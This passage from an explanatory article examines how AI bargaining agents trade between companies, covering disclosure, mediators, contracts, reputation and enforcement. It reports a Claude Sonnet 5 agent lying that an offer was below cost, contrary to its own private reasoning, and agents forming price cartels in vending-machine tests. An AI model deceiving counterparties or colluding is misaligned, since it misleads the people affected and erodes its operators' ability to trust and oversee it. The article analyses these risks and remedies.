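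| Setting and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Resource swap, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource swap, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource swap, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auction, full information lowered the gains for nine of the ten models. The prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, but too many pairs failed to trade. Suppose an item costs a seller 30 and is worth 80 to a buyer. If both know this, the buyer may bid 40 and the seller may ask 70, each hoping to keep most of the difference. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade, and they lose a gain of 50 because the auction allowed no second attempt.

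When agents bargained over a single item, full information sometimes produced more agreements but less even ones. With a limit of six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent, but its score for how evenly the two sides split the gain fell from 0.89 to 0.17. An even split scores 1 and a 90:10 split scores 0.36. The agent that made the first offer usually took nearly all of the gain.

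Telling agents less won't work in every marketplace, though. Coarse information was enough only when good deals were easy to find, as they were with two resources to trade. With ten resources, exact values helped all ten models find better swaps and raised the final gains of nine of them.

Some agents made misleading claims. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose item had cost it 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, claiming it was below cost, although its private reasoning had just noted a profit of 2.6. The GPT-5.1 buyer concluded that the cost was probably a little above 25 and raised its offer to 26, just below the 26.6 that the item was worth to it. The seller rejected that offer too and ended up with nothing.

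Sonnet 5 also tried to accept money-losing deals 13 times in 180 haggling sessions with least or coarse information. In 11 of those cases, it gave reasons for rejecting the offer in its written explanation. A safeguard in the experiment's software blocked all 13 attempts. This safeguard requires less knowledge than any other rule change discussed here, because a company can compare a price with its own limit without knowing anything about the other side.

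Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, which proposed a swap that both agents could reject. In tests of four models on the same 30 markets, direct negotiation worked better with coarse information than with full information, while the fully informed mediator came close to the maximum possible gain. It seems better to give exact figures to a neutral party than to the negotiators. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, whereas real companies would have to report their own.

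### Wrong figures, false reports and new names

A company has the same reasons to misstate its values to a mediator as it does when haggling directly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too. A mediator can still reduce the problem by choosing when to ask. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In some pairs, after the two sides had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each in confidence and proposed a revision, which took effect only if both accepted. A buyer with an urgent deadline would hide it during the haggling, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale.

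Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The revision left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms, such as payment dates and how the domain would be transferred. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the interviews. Some of that difference may come from the extra attention, and the experiment didn't measure whether people told the model the truth. Two companies that trade every month also have more to hide than two strangers trading one domain, because what B reveals after the March deal could affect the price in April.

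Contracts have a similar weakness. In the parts swap, a payment of 3 is enough because cheating gains a company 2. If B secretly gains 9 by sending bad parts to an honest partner, it will sign the contract, cheat and pay. The drafter can set a much larger payment, but then A gains more by falsely reporting good parts as bad. The companies therefore need an inspector neither controls. An agent may also draft a bad contract because it doesn't know what its own side wants, as with the agents in Project Swap.

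Reputation systems fail if a cheat can return under another name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists them among the remedies for deceptive bargaining but notes that they depend on persistent identity. An operator can delete an agent and start another in seconds, so an agent's identity may not last. A marketplace can instead attach the agent's track record to the company that operates it, and ask for a deposit that would make starting again under a new name expensive. Even then, the record may come from a model that the company has since replaced, and successive models can behave quite differently.

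The devices that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents may be collusion at everyone else's expense. A contract can make it unprofitable to undercut a cartel in the same way that it can make it unprofitable to send bad parts. Agents in the vending-machine tests formed cartels even without such devices.

### Who enforces the rules between companies

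All these remedies need someone to run the mediator, collect the payments or keep the records. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to who can do this. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any rules it likes. In the second, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules as a condition of taking part. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, which has no central authority.

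A and B can use all four devices in the second tier. The marketplace can enforce message formats, hold payments and publish records, and its terms can define acceptable bargaining. The report also recommends that agents get human approval before committing to large or irreversible deals, and that the rules allow time to cancel them. Some facts can be certified without disclosing the details, so B's agent could prove that it has enough funds without revealing its balance.

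Enforcement between companies is slow, however. Once A's agent has made a binding commitment or sent data to B, A can't reverse that alone. It needs B's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which work at human speed, and the agents may complete many more deals before anyone rules on the first. Neither company can inspect the other's agent or, by default, its logs, so it is hard to show who was at fault. The two agents may also have followed the same contract in good faith but understood a term such as "deadline" differently, as the models did with announcements.

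Companies may not agree on the rules. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies choose how to build their bargaining agents, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without a ban on the tool, each company earns 3.90. If a platform bans it, the company that loses the tool earns 3.85 and the other earns 4.62. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the company that loses the tool would vote against the ban unless the other shared its gain. A platform with enough power could impose the ban anyway. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that in decentralised settings there is often nobody who could impose or collect payments.

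In the third tier, Reid and colleagues expect distrust of strangers to be the default, with each company containing and verifying every interaction. Voluntary standards and shared public infrastructure might improve on that over time. A company can enter this tier without noticing if it builds a service for human customers and some of them start sending agents. Until shared rules exist there, A's agent has only the protections its own company can apply, such as small orders, payment after inspection, and software that rejects any deal worse than no deal.
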